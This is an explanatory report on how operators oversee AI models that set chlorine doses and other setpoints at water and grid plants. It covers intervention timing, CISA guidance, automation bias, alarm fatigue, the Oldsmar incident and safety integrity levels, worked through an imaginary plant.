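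The operator of the example plant is therefore in the loop in the advisory and approval versions. In the autonomous version, the operator is on the loop while watching and out of the loop if the control room is empty all night. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human in the loop" more loosely, for people who give real-time feedback to guide or correct a system's outputs. An attentive operator would meet that description in all three versions, although only the autonomous version can change the dose without the operator acting first.

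If software applies a proposed change after a timeout unless the operator rejects it, the operator has a veto, even if the interface calls it approval. For example, the software might display a new setpoint for five minutes and then apply it, even though the operator was on the phone and did not respond. That operator is on the loop, but would be in the loop if the software discarded the proposal when the five minutes ran out.

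A single approval for a whole day is harder to classify. A schedule with one setpoint every 15 minutes has 96 in a day. An operator who approves it at 6 am is in the loop for the schedule as a whole, because none of it takes effect without approval. By 3 pm, each setpoint takes effect unless someone intervenes, so the operator is on the loop for the individual changes. Baum and Laux make the same point about a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes but chooses its own route.

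The operator might instead approve a range and let the model choose setpoints within it during the day. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, and count it as being on the loop if the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. One advantage over the fixed list is that the model can respond to changes in the river if a storm arrives at noon, while the list would still follow the morning's forecast.

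A remote operator who covers ten such sites is nominally on the loop. Together, the ten models make 40 changes an hour, or one every 90 seconds. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking an hour's changes takes two hours. In practice, the operator supervises only the site on the screen and is out of the loop for the others until an alarm sounds. Several alarms may sound at once, because a storm that muddies one river often muddies others nearby.

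An operator whose only information comes from the model can pass the test and still add almost nothing. Suppose the approval screen shows the model's forecast and the model's corrected version of the analyser reading, but no raw data. The operator is in the loop, because nothing happens without a press of the button, but has nothing to compare with the model's account. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this problem. Let b be the chance that the model errs in given conditions, and t the chance that the reviewer misses the error. The average chance that an error gets past both is

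E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over all conditions. Cov, the covariance, is positive when the model and the reviewer tend to fail in the same conditions.

In an invented example, storms affect 10% of proposals. The model errs in 2% of its proposals in dry weather and 30% in storms. The operator misses 10% of errors in dry weather but 90% in storms, when the model's screen gives no sign of trouble. Multiplying the average error rate (4.8%) by the average miss rate (18%) suggests that 0.9% of proposals are errors that get through, but the true figure is 2.9%. Ghanem wrote about software security. He hypothesizes that reviewers lose independence when they see the machine's verdict before forming their own, but describes this as untested.

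### The time condition

A supervisor can prevent harm only if the whole correction fits into the time available:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + process response < time to intervene

The time to intervene runs from the start of the fault to the last moment when a correction can still prevent harm. A correction here means a change in the water or the grid itself, so the process response belongs on the left-hand side.

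At the example plant, the model sends a faulty setpoint of 0.5 mg/L at minute 0, with no operating limits to stop it. Harm begins when water with a residual below 0.8 mg/L leaves the contact tank. For simplicity, the pump follows each setpoint at once, and the response times are fixed. Diagnosis takes 5 minutes, the decision takes 2 and the action takes 1. All times in the table are in minutes.

| Arrangement | Detection | Diagnosis, decision, action | Process response | Total | Time to intervene | In time? |
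|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet analyser; operator corrects the dose | 40 | 8 | 40 | 88 | 40 | No |
| Outlet analyser; operator closes the outlet valve | 40 | 8 | 1 | 49 | 40 | No |
| Second analyser 5 minutes after dosing; operator closes the outlet valve | 5 | 8 | 1 | 14 | 40 | Yes |
| Outlet analyser and a rate limit, alarm at 0.95 mg/L; operator corrects the dose | 40 | 8 | 40 | 88 | 100 | Yes |
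| Outlet analyser and a rate limit, alarm at 0.90 mg/L; operator corrects the dose | 55 | 8 | 40 | 103 | 100 | No |

With only the outlet analyser, detection takes up the whole time to intervene. Even if the operator is quick, skilled and alert, the town still gets 48 minutes of under-dosed water, or 9 minutes if the operator closes the valve. The interlock on that valve would do better because it needs no diagnosis, but it depends on the same analyser. These figures are slightly optimistic, because a tenth of the water passes through the tank in less than 40 minutes.

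With an earlier sensor, the operator learns of the problem in time to close the outlet valve and run the bad water to waste. Correcting the dose alone would not be enough, because the under-dosed water already in the tank would still reach the outlet. The second analyser can show that the pump is adding too little chlorine, but not how much chlorine muddy river water will use up over the next 35 minutes.

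A rate limit instead lengthens the time to intervene. If the PLC lets the setpoint move by no more than 0.05 mg/L every 15 minutes, the setpoint falls below 0.8 mg/L at minute 60, and the first harmful water reaches the outlet at minute 100. The operator's correction still takes 88 minutes, but it now arrives in time. Lowering the alarm threshold to 0.90 mg/L, perhaps because operators are tired of false alarms, would make the correction three minutes late. The threshold must also be a fixed value, because an alarm that compared the reading with the model's own setpoint would not sound while the loop held the residual at a wrong setpoint.

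Some faults leave no room for a supervisor at all. When a pump trips, meaning that it stops suddenly, the change in flow sends a pressure wave along the pipe at roughly 1,000 metres a second. In a 2 km main the wave is back in 4 seconds. The size of the pressure change is approximately

water density × wave speed × change in water speed

so abruptly stopping water that moves at 1 metre a second produces about 10 bar, enough to burst a weak pipe. A flywheel on the pump slows the change much as a rate limit does, but it gains seconds rather than minutes.

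Grid frequency can fall just as quickly. When a power station fails, the spinning generators that remain give up stored energy and slow down. Before any of them increases its output, the frequency falls at a rate of approximately

normal frequency × share of generation lost ÷ (2 × H)

where H is the stored energy divided by the generators' rated power, in seconds. On a 50 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds, losing 10% of generation makes the frequency fall by about 0.6 Hz a second. It reaches 49 Hz, where automatic equipment might start disconnecting customers, in 1.6 seconds. An operator could not read the alarm in that time.

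People can still control such systems by deciding earlier. Baum and Laux point out that a driver can't supervise emergency braking as it happens, but might be able to set in advance when it triggers. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person authorise a set of actions in advance, with bounds, for cases where there is too little time for a competent review. He requires those actions to be reversible within a tolerable time, but accepts that physical systems need separate treatment because reversal is often impossible. The example plant's operator can restore a chlorine dose in a minute but can't recall water that has already been dosed.

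### What CISA and its partners advise

The voluntary joint guidance of December 2025 distinguishes passive AI systems from active ones. For a passive system, CISA suggests putting its recommendations through existing change management, the procedure by which a plant reviews, approves and records changes. That works well for a proposal to recalibrate an analyser less often. It would be impractical for 96 setpoints a day, so a utility would probably have to approve a range once through change management and treat setpoints within it as routine operation.

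CISA urges caution with active systems, which directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it, leaving too little time to intervene. Where AI updates control logic, CISA recommends using safety thresholds, alternative sensor output or state changes to add points where a person intervenes. The same methods would suit a model that changes setpoints. At the example plant, any cut of more than 0.05 mg/L could wait for the operator, as could any proposal made while two analysers disagree. When the river is muddy, the model could switch from acting to advising. The operator is in the loop at these points only if the model waits, and is on the loop if crossing a threshold merely sounds an alarm while the dose changes.

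CISA also tells owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". This can only sensibly be read as allowing some such control. The same guidance lists small models in PLCs that balance loads among its examples of AI use, and asks owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. Those thresholds would have little purpose if a person approved every action. CISA also uses stronger wording when it wants to, as in its warning that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

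It is unclear how much active control remains acceptable. An owner could limit the number of functions, the range of each, the hours of operation or the conditions, but CISA gives no figure for any of these. A utility could claim to follow the advice whether it lets a model choose setpoints between 0.9 and 1.2 mg/L overnight or never lets a model act alone.

CISA gives two reasons, safety and latency, which clarify its meaning a little. Latency is the delay before a system responds, and CISA warns that AI may be too slow for some control tasks. Human approval would add to the delay, so tasks that need a fast response belong with conventional automation. On safety, the most useful reading is that a model may act alone only where a supervisor can meet the time condition or where operating limits prevent the harm without human intervention. CISA does not state that rule, and a cautious utility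 could reasonably choose a stricter one.

### What real oversight requires

Effective oversight depends on more than the overseer's place in the process. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation assigns and trains people, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces harm. Overseers need to receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to act, and an action that works in the circumstances. Ghanem pairs similar conditions with measurements, and the table adapts several of these measurements to the chlorine model.

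| Condition | At the example plant | How the utility can check |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The operator sees raw readings from two analysers and can test a water sample by hand | Operators record their own judgement before seeing the proposal, and the utility counts disagreements |
| Time | The operator can finish a check and a correction before harm begins | Compare typical review times with the time available, and watch the length of the queue |
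| Competence | The operator can set the dose without the model | Plant faults in exercises and measure how many the operator catches unaided |
| Authority | The operator may overrule the model at 3 am without asking a manager | Review past refusals and how managers responded |
| A working stop | A switch on the PLC blocks the model and restores a setpoint of 1.0 mg/L | Time the switch in regular drills |

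Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another. An operator with full authority and a fast switch still has no reason to intervene if every screen shows the same mistake the model made. To give operators independent information, CISA suggests that staff learn to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that reactor operators already use alternate instruments to spot a faulty indication.

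The stop needs particular care because chlorine dosing must continue when the model is switched off. The fallback has to work even if the model's computer has frozen. The three nuclear regulators add that a plant should plan how a person takes control, and when and how the AI gets it back. If the model resumed automatically after ten minutes, it could undo a correction while the operator was still investigating.

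Refusals suggest that operators are reviewing a machine's recommendations, but a low refusal rate is hard to interpret by itself. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing it. The near-total acceptance of recommendations in Pima County could mean either that the model was excellent or that the checks were light. Planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them would be a better test.

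Gaube and colleagues also warn against giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They applied their template for describing oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to a utility. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A plant operator and a remote control centre could easily do the same.

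### Is it safest to approve every action?

The case for approving every action seems strong. A bad setpoint can't reach the pump until someone accepts it, so the 40-minute delay at the outlet no longer matters. Operators may also know things that the model doesn't, such as a repair planned for the afternoon. According to CISA, taking part in decisions keeps them trained for emergencies. An interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) supports a human in the loop for the energy industry, and would release people from that role step by step as confidence grows. The argument assumes that operators recognise most bad proposals and that the plant stays safe while a proposal waits.

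Waiting for approval is not always safe. If rain muddies the river and the model proposes raising the chlorine residual from 1.0 to 1.2 mg/L, an operator who takes half an hour to approve the change lets 30 minutes of under-chlorinated water into the tank, because the old setpoint, which suited clearer water, stays in place until then. The operator could instead let the model raise the dose without approval, up to a fixed maximum, and require approval only for cuts. This would avoid the delay in raising chlorine, but people would no longer approve every action. It would not help with a pump trip, where no approval could arrive in time.

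Workload is easier to calculate. Reviewing 96 proposals a day at three minutes each takes 4.8 hours. One site could perhaps do this, although the staff time might cost more than the chlorine it saves. Ten sites would need two people on duty at all hours, doing nothing else.

Few operators would keep up three-minute checks under that load, and approval would become routine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study in which tutors reviewed an AI system's answers to students, takes the same view. Replacing approval with supervision does not necessarily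 solve this problem, because a supervisor's vigilance can also fade.

Ghanem goes further and predicts that, at high volume, checking a sample of actions afterwards will catch more errors than approving each one, provided the machine works within firm bounds. He offers this as a hypothesis, but a simple count can favour approval. An auditor who checks 10% of setpoints sees only about a tenth of the errors, so even a bored operator who catches 30% of them catches more, and does so before the dose changes. Sampling is better only if errors repeat, so that finding one leads to a repair that prevents the rest, or if operating limits have already made each error nearly harmless. The example plant could meet both conditions, but a utility would have to show that it does.

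Approval also gives the operator two jobs, running the process and checking it. Baum and Laux warn that someone who must act for a process to continue may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They recommend adding a reviewer independent of the daily work. At the example plant, that could be an engineer who does not approve setpoints but compares a week of them with laboratory results.

The case for approval is strongest where proposals are rare, waiting does no harm and the reviewer has independent information. The plan to recalibrate the chlorine analyser every three months meets these conditions, as does any proposal to retrain the model or widen its limits, which Ghanem always reserves for people. For routine setpoints, the plant could ask for approval only when the model proposes a large cut, the analysers give conflicting readings or the river is muddy. If that reduced requests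 from 96 a day to five, the operator could spend ten minutes on each, or 50 minutes a day.

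## How well operators catch automation errors

An operator who approves or supervises the model's setpoints protects the water only if they notice the bad ones. Psychologists studied this ability decades before machine learning reached control rooms. Four problems recur in their work: operators lose track of the process, lose the skill to run it by hand, follow a machine's advice against other evidence, and stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

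### Losing track of the process

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, then leave those people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. One such task is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. The system therefore needs an alarm, and someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. They can also make the numbers up. Before the water at Walkerton, Ontario, made people ill in 2000, operators there logged chlorine readings they never took.

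Someone who runs a process by hand has an up-to-date picture of what it is doing and what it will do next, which psychologists call situation awareness. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly takes over from the chlorine model lacks this picture. The screen shows a residual of 0.9 mg/L, but the operator may not know that the model has already raised the dose twice and that the stronger water is halfway through the tank. Raising the dose again would make the residual overshoot.

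In 1995 Endsley and Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program built on specialists' knowledge. When the expert system failed, low awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control people had kept. They thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from working with the information to passively receiving it. This suggests that an operator who works out a setpoint before seeing the model's will stay more aware than one who only reads the model's answer.

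Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge pointed out. If the example plant's dosing line starts to leak, the PID loop speeds up the pump and the residual stays at 1.0 mg/L. The reading begins to fall only when the pump reaches its top speed. An alarm on pump speed would reveal the leak earlier than an alarm on the residual.

### Losing the skill to take over

An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so Bainbridge argued that a former expert who has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner. With the 40-minute delay at the example plant, an operator out of practice might raise the dose, see no change after ten minutes and raise it again, as a badly tuned controller would.

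Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, and the faults that automation can't handle tend to be unusual ones that take more skill than average. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. At one plant, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much skill matters to operators.

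Bainbridge based this argument on older studies and did not measure how fast skill fades in a working plant. It is still an open question whether people who have only ever monitored a plant will be able to intervene in it. Bye (2026) raises this question in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a discussion paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

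Some researchers expect automation to improve performance when it works and worsen it when it fails, with both effects growing as the automation does more. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supports it.

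Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by amount of automation and again by result. It treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. The table shows the average correlation between the two rankings.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average correlation | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
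| Routine performance of the main task | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 4 no relation, 2 better |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

The improvement in routine performance is well supported, but the losses are less certain. They were statistically significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, and the analysis gave every experiment equal weight regardless of size.

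The trade-off looked sharpest when automation went from helping people understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. Across six experiments that compared the two, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured it. If it holds, even the advisory version of the chlorine model is the riskier kind, because it recommends a setpoint. A screen that showed only the forecast chlorine residual would leave the choice to the operator.

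Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions of the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with a computerised procedure system at one of three levels of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it will fall. The predicted changes in workload and in performance during failures didn't appear.

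Both sets of results could be right, and they may differ because different things failed. In the nuclear experiment, a valve failed to close while the procedure system kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns a failure of the aid itself. At the example plant, a working model may well give the operator more time to find a stuck dosing valve, but the same operator may still miss a bad setpoint that the model recommends.

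Wickens and colleagues also dispute how the experiment measured awareness. It tested whether operators knew which plant measurements were most important at a given moment, which partly reflects general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that the outlet residual matters in a storm without knowing that it has fallen to 0.85 mg/L. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, as they reported more trouble staying in touch with the process when automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight than the performance results, which is defensible, but the ratings addressed the question most directly.

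The small number of crews may also matter. Each condition had eight, and on a simple sign test, even seven of the eight getting worse would not be significant at the 5% level (two-sided p = 0.07). The study's analysis may have been more sensitive, and it did detect the change in awareness. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

The meta-analysis covers a failure that is more relevant to a water utility than the one in the nuclear experiment. However, most of the people in the meta-analysis were students, and the nuclear experiment's participants were much more suitable. A better test would let experienced operators use the chlorine model for several weeks and then have it make a mistake.

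### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review for nuclear safety analysts, divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert. For example, an operator might not check how muddy the river is because the model's screen shows no warning. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by approving a lower chlorine setpoint when a hand test shows the residual is already low.

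Automation bias gets worse when an aid has a good record, because checking it rarely finds an error. Stein argues that an aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after its users have learned that they needn't check it. Intending to resist the bias offers little protection. In one set of simulator studies, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert then did so.

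Little evidence exists on how control-room operators respond to advice from modern AI. Bye leaves to future research whether operators would trust a language model's diagnosis when it was wrong, or distrust it when it was right. Stein relies mainly on medicine, where the experiments are larger. In a randomised study, clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. In another experiment, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57% to 48% when researchers deliberately made the machine's readings wrong.

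Suppose the figures from the randomised study applied to the chlorine model, which gives accurate advice in dry weather and biased advice in storms, and that storms account for 10% of decisions. Using the smaller benefit, the average change in the operator's accuracy would be

0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 ≈ +1.5 percentage points

so the monthly report would show an improvement, although decisions in storms had become much worse. Operators may not behave like clinicians reading written cases. They see the effect of a setpoint at the outlet 40 minutes later, which could correct a mistake or, if the analyser is wrong too, confirm it.

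An organisation's training can encourage automation bias. During the Iraq war in 2003, crews of the US Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. According to Stein, a later analysis found that training had put too little emphasis on independently checking the system's classifications.

### One real alarm in a hundred

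Alarms create a different problem, because an operator may quite reasonably learn to ignore them. Suppose software at the example plant checks for chlorine faults, and one check in 10,000 coincides with a real fault. The software detects 99% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. In 10,000 checks it therefore produces, on average,

1 × 0.99 = 0.99 real alarms

9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

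and only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If the software checks every 15 minutes, 10,000 checks take 104 days. The operator gets roughly one alarm a day, and a real one about every 15 weeks. With 50 such detectors in the plant, an alarm would sound about every half hour. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead them to make further mistakes.

Dismissing an alarm without looking is the right decision 99 times in 100, and each harmless dismissal makes the next one easier. If the operator investigates a random half of the alarms, the plant catches 49.5% of the faults, although the software detects 99%. At ten minutes per alarm, investigating all of them takes about 17 hours of work for each real fault found, which may be worthwhile if the fault would have sent under-dosed water to a town.

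The plant can also make the alarms more believable. In the table, the detection and false-alarm rates for the higher threshold are invented, and each analyser in the other rows performs like the original detector.

| Alarm rule | Faults detected | False alarms in 10,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyser | 99% | 100 | 1 in 102 |
| One analyser, higher threshold | 90% | 10 | 1 in 12 |
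| Two independent analysers must agree | 98% | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Two must agree, but share a tenth of their false alarms | 98% | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| Either of two independent analysers is enough | 99.99% | 199 | 1 in 200 |

The higher threshold misses ten times as many faults as the original. But if it makes operators confident enough to investigate every alarm, the plant catches 90% of faults instead of 49.5%. Requiring two analysers to agree works better still if they fail independently. If both take water from the same sample line, a loss of flow can disturb both readings, and most of the benefit disappears.

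The share of alarms that are real also changes with the weather. If a storm raises the rate of real faults to one check in 100, half of the alarms from the single analyser are real. An operator who learned in dry weather to dismiss that alarm will probably keep dismissing it in a storm, when it deserves attention. Storms and large disturbances can also set off many alarms at once. Operators often read these together as a pattern that shows the state of the plant, and Bye suggests that AI, possibly even a language model, could filter them to supplement the operator's own analysis. A filter that was right 94% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, would still hide six of every 100 real alarms.

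### Oldsmar, 2021

The best-known case of an operator catching a dangerous setpoint happened in Oldsmar, Florida, on 5 February 2021. An operator at the city's water plant saw the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that makes water less acidic, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and immediately changed it back. Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced that an intruder had made the change through remote-access software.

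That account is now in doubt. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, said that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and that the operator had probably made the change by mistake. The FBI said it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. The operator may therefore have corrected their own mistake.

In both accounts, the error was unusually easy to catch because the new setpoint was 111 times the old one. In the sheriff's version, the operator also watched the cursor move across the screen. An operator would have neither clue if a model lowered the chlorine setpoint from 1.0 to 0.85 mg/L. The sheriff also said that the operator had noticed someone using the remote software earlier that day but thought little of it, because supervisors often used it.

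Oldsmar also had barriers other than the operator. Gualtieri said that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers and that acidity checks would have caught the change before then. That left far more time to intervene than the 40 minutes at the example plant. A fixed limit in the PLC could also have rejected the setpoint of 11,100 parts per million without anyone watching. The incident is therefore weak evidence that operators notice bad setpoints, though it is a good argument for having several barriers.

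### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Manual practice has the longest history. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that isn't practical. The right length depends on the process. At the example plant, an operator who corrects the dose ten minutes into a one-hour session sees the result 40 minutes later, and so gets feedback on only one correction. A simulator that runs faster than the plant would allow many more corrections. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

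Practice with automation that fails has better experimental support. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias more when pilots experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them about failures, though some bias remains. For the chlorine model, such training could include a simulated storm in which the model recommends too little chlorine and gives no sign of trouble.

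Bye raises what he calls a wild idea: an AI system could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. Bainbridge had already warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She also cited a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Simulator drills avoid most of this difficulty because bad advice there doesn't affect the real plant.

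Displaying the model's uncertainty could plausibly help operators catch errors, but this is less well tested. Stein recommends such displays for AI-assisted safety reviews, but cites a systematic review in which automation bias persisted among people who knew that the system was imperfect. A permanent notice that the model may be wrong is therefore unlikely to help. A display that changes with conditions might help, but only if the model's uncertainty rises when its errors do. For example, in a storm unlike any in its data, a model trained mostly on clear water could wrongly forecast a residual of 0.95 mg/L, give or take 0.02, and the narrow range would make the forecast more convincing.

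Independent readings, which CISA recommends, are the most direct way to expose such an error. *Building The Augmented Operator* (Newton, 2026), an opinion article for water managers, suggests comparing a model's recommendations with laboratory results or jar tests, in which staff try different chemical doses on small samples of water. Neither CISA nor Newton reports testing this advice, and people in the automation-bias experiments sometimes followed the machine even with contradictory evidence in front of them. The example plant would do better to connect the second analyser to an alarm or the outlet shut-off valve than to just display its reading on the screen.

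The evidence is most discouraging for explanations, which made no statistically significant difference to the effect of biased advice in the randomised study of clinicians. Accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below the starting level without explanations and 9.1 points with them. CISA nevertheless advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output. Such documentation may still help engineers diagnose a fault afterwards.

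It might work better to show operators what the automation is doing to the process and why. Bye draws on a distinction between this and showing how the automation works inside. For the chlorine model, a line could state that the recommended dose is lower because the model predicts the river will clear by noon, which the operator can check by looking at the river.

Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable for the outcome made fewer errors of omission and commission, but having to follow a procedure did not reduce errors as much. A utility that wants two people to check the chlorine model should therefore make each responsible for a separate check, such as the raw analyser readings for one and the hand test for the other.

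## Safety and reliability requirements that limit AI control

Operators will miss some of the model's bad setpoints, so the example plant needs equipment that stops those setpoints from harming anyone. How reliable each part of the system has to be depends on its job. The chlorine model is an optimiser, and an ordinary mistake, such as proposing 1.1 mg/L when 1.0 would do, only wastes a little chlorine until the next proposal. The interlock on the outlet valve is a safety function. It may go unused for years, but it has to work the first time it is needed, because people may drink the water before anyone can correct a failure.

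An error rate that is acceptable for an optimiser can be poor for a safety function. If a model chooses about 100 setpoints a day and gets one in 100 slightly wrong, it makes about one small mistake a day. But an interlock that fails one in every 100 times the plant needs it meets only the lowest of the four safety integrity levels.

### Safety integrity levels

The grades come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, which applies the same approach to process plants. Both standards cover functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains that IEC 61508 ties each safety function to a specific hazardous event. For the interlock, the event is under-chlorinated water leaving the contact tank.

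The four grades are called safety integrity levels (SILs). If a plant needs a function no more than once a year, the level depends on the average chance that the function fails when needed. If the plant needs it more often, or all the time, the level depends on how frequently it fails dangerously.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Average time between dangerous failures, for frequent or continuous use |
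|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Many dangerous faults in an interlock stay hidden. The outlet valve could seize in the open position in March, and nobody would know until a test or an emergency. For a single chain of sensor, logic and valve, the average chance of failure when needed is approximately

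rate of hidden dangerous failures × time between tests ÷ 2

because a fault that starts at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average. If the chain fails in this way once in 100 years and staff test it every year, the chance is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is in the SIL 2 range. If they test it only every four years, the chance rises to 1 in 50 and the interlock drops to SIL 1. (A good figure doesn't earn the level by itself, because the standards also have requirements for redundancy and for how engineers specify, build and check the equipment.)

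The model can make the plant more dangerous without altering the interlock. Suppose that pump failures and similar faults make the disinfectant residual dangerously low once in ten years. With an interlock that fails 1 time in 200, unsafe water gets through about once in 2,000 years. If the model's mistakes make the residual dangerously low once a year, unsafe water gets through about once in 200 years. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC hold as a key principle that a nuclear plant should not place undue demands on its reactor protection.

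This arithmetic works only if the interlock is independent of the ordinary controls. If both used the same PLC, one fault could cut the dose and disable the interlock. IEC 61511 therefore lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from its ordinary control system. The same cap applies to operating limits that an engineer programs into the example plant's ordinary PLC, though these limits are still worth having.

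Without the limits and the interlock, the model would have to perform the safety function continuously. Even SIL 1, the least strict level, would then allow no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The model produces four setpoints an hour, so no more than one in 400,000 could be dangerous. A model that made a dangerous mistake once in 100 setpoints would fail 4,000 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

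### Why a learned model struggles to qualify

Safety engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. Valve wear causes random failures at some average rate, and a yearly test shows whether the valve still works. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design and happens whenever that cause is present. If an AI model that controls chlorine dosing adds too little to muddy water at 3 °C, it will do so in every storm that produces those conditions until someone changes the model. Repeating last year's test on the same data would give the same answers, so engineers can't estimate the model's probability of failure with the formula they use for the valve.

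Ordinary software also has systematic failures, which engineers control by writing down what the program must do, tracing each requirement to a piece of code and testing both. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists several reasons why this works badly for learned models. Its full text is also available as an identical Indian standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

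The model is hard to test partly because its training data takes the place of a specification. The data contains no explicit rule that the residual must rise when the river is cold, so a tester has no requirement to check the behaviour against. The model's behaviours are also hard to separate. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually add a safeguard against one hazard and test it alone. But if the example plant retrains its model on more storm data, the new version may handle storms better and frosty mornings worse, so staff have to test everything again.

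Test coverage is also harder to establish for a neural network than for a short PLC program. A tester can check that the PLC program has run through each of its branches, which correspond roughly to situations in the plant. A neural network has no comparable branches to check. Its accuracy on a large test set gives a statistical estimate of its error rate, but only for conditions like those in the test set. The estimate may not hold in winter, for example, if the model was trained and tested on data from April to October.

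These objections apply less to simple models. Suppose the chlorine model were a straight-line formula that raised the setpoint by a fixed amount for each unit of cloudiness in the river. An engineer could check every value it might produce, even if a computer had found the slope from data. According to TR 5469, engineers can sometimes apply the existing standards to such a model. The three nuclear regulators likewise prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because people can analyse how it fails.

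### What the AI safety standards cover

Established functional safety standards give little guidance on AI, and ISO/IEC note that some forbid it. IEC 61508 is slightly less strict, as its software requirements list using AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above.

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by how close the AI is to a safety function, but compliance is voluntary. The examples in the table come from the imaginary waterworks.

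| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make its decisions | A model decides when to close the outlet valve |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but can't make its decisions | A model checks the health of the interlock's analyser |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A model helps to write the interlock's program |
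| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The chlorine model's mistakes make the interlock act more often |
| D | Outside it, and separated well enough to have no effect | A model on an isolated computer forecasts chlorine purchases |

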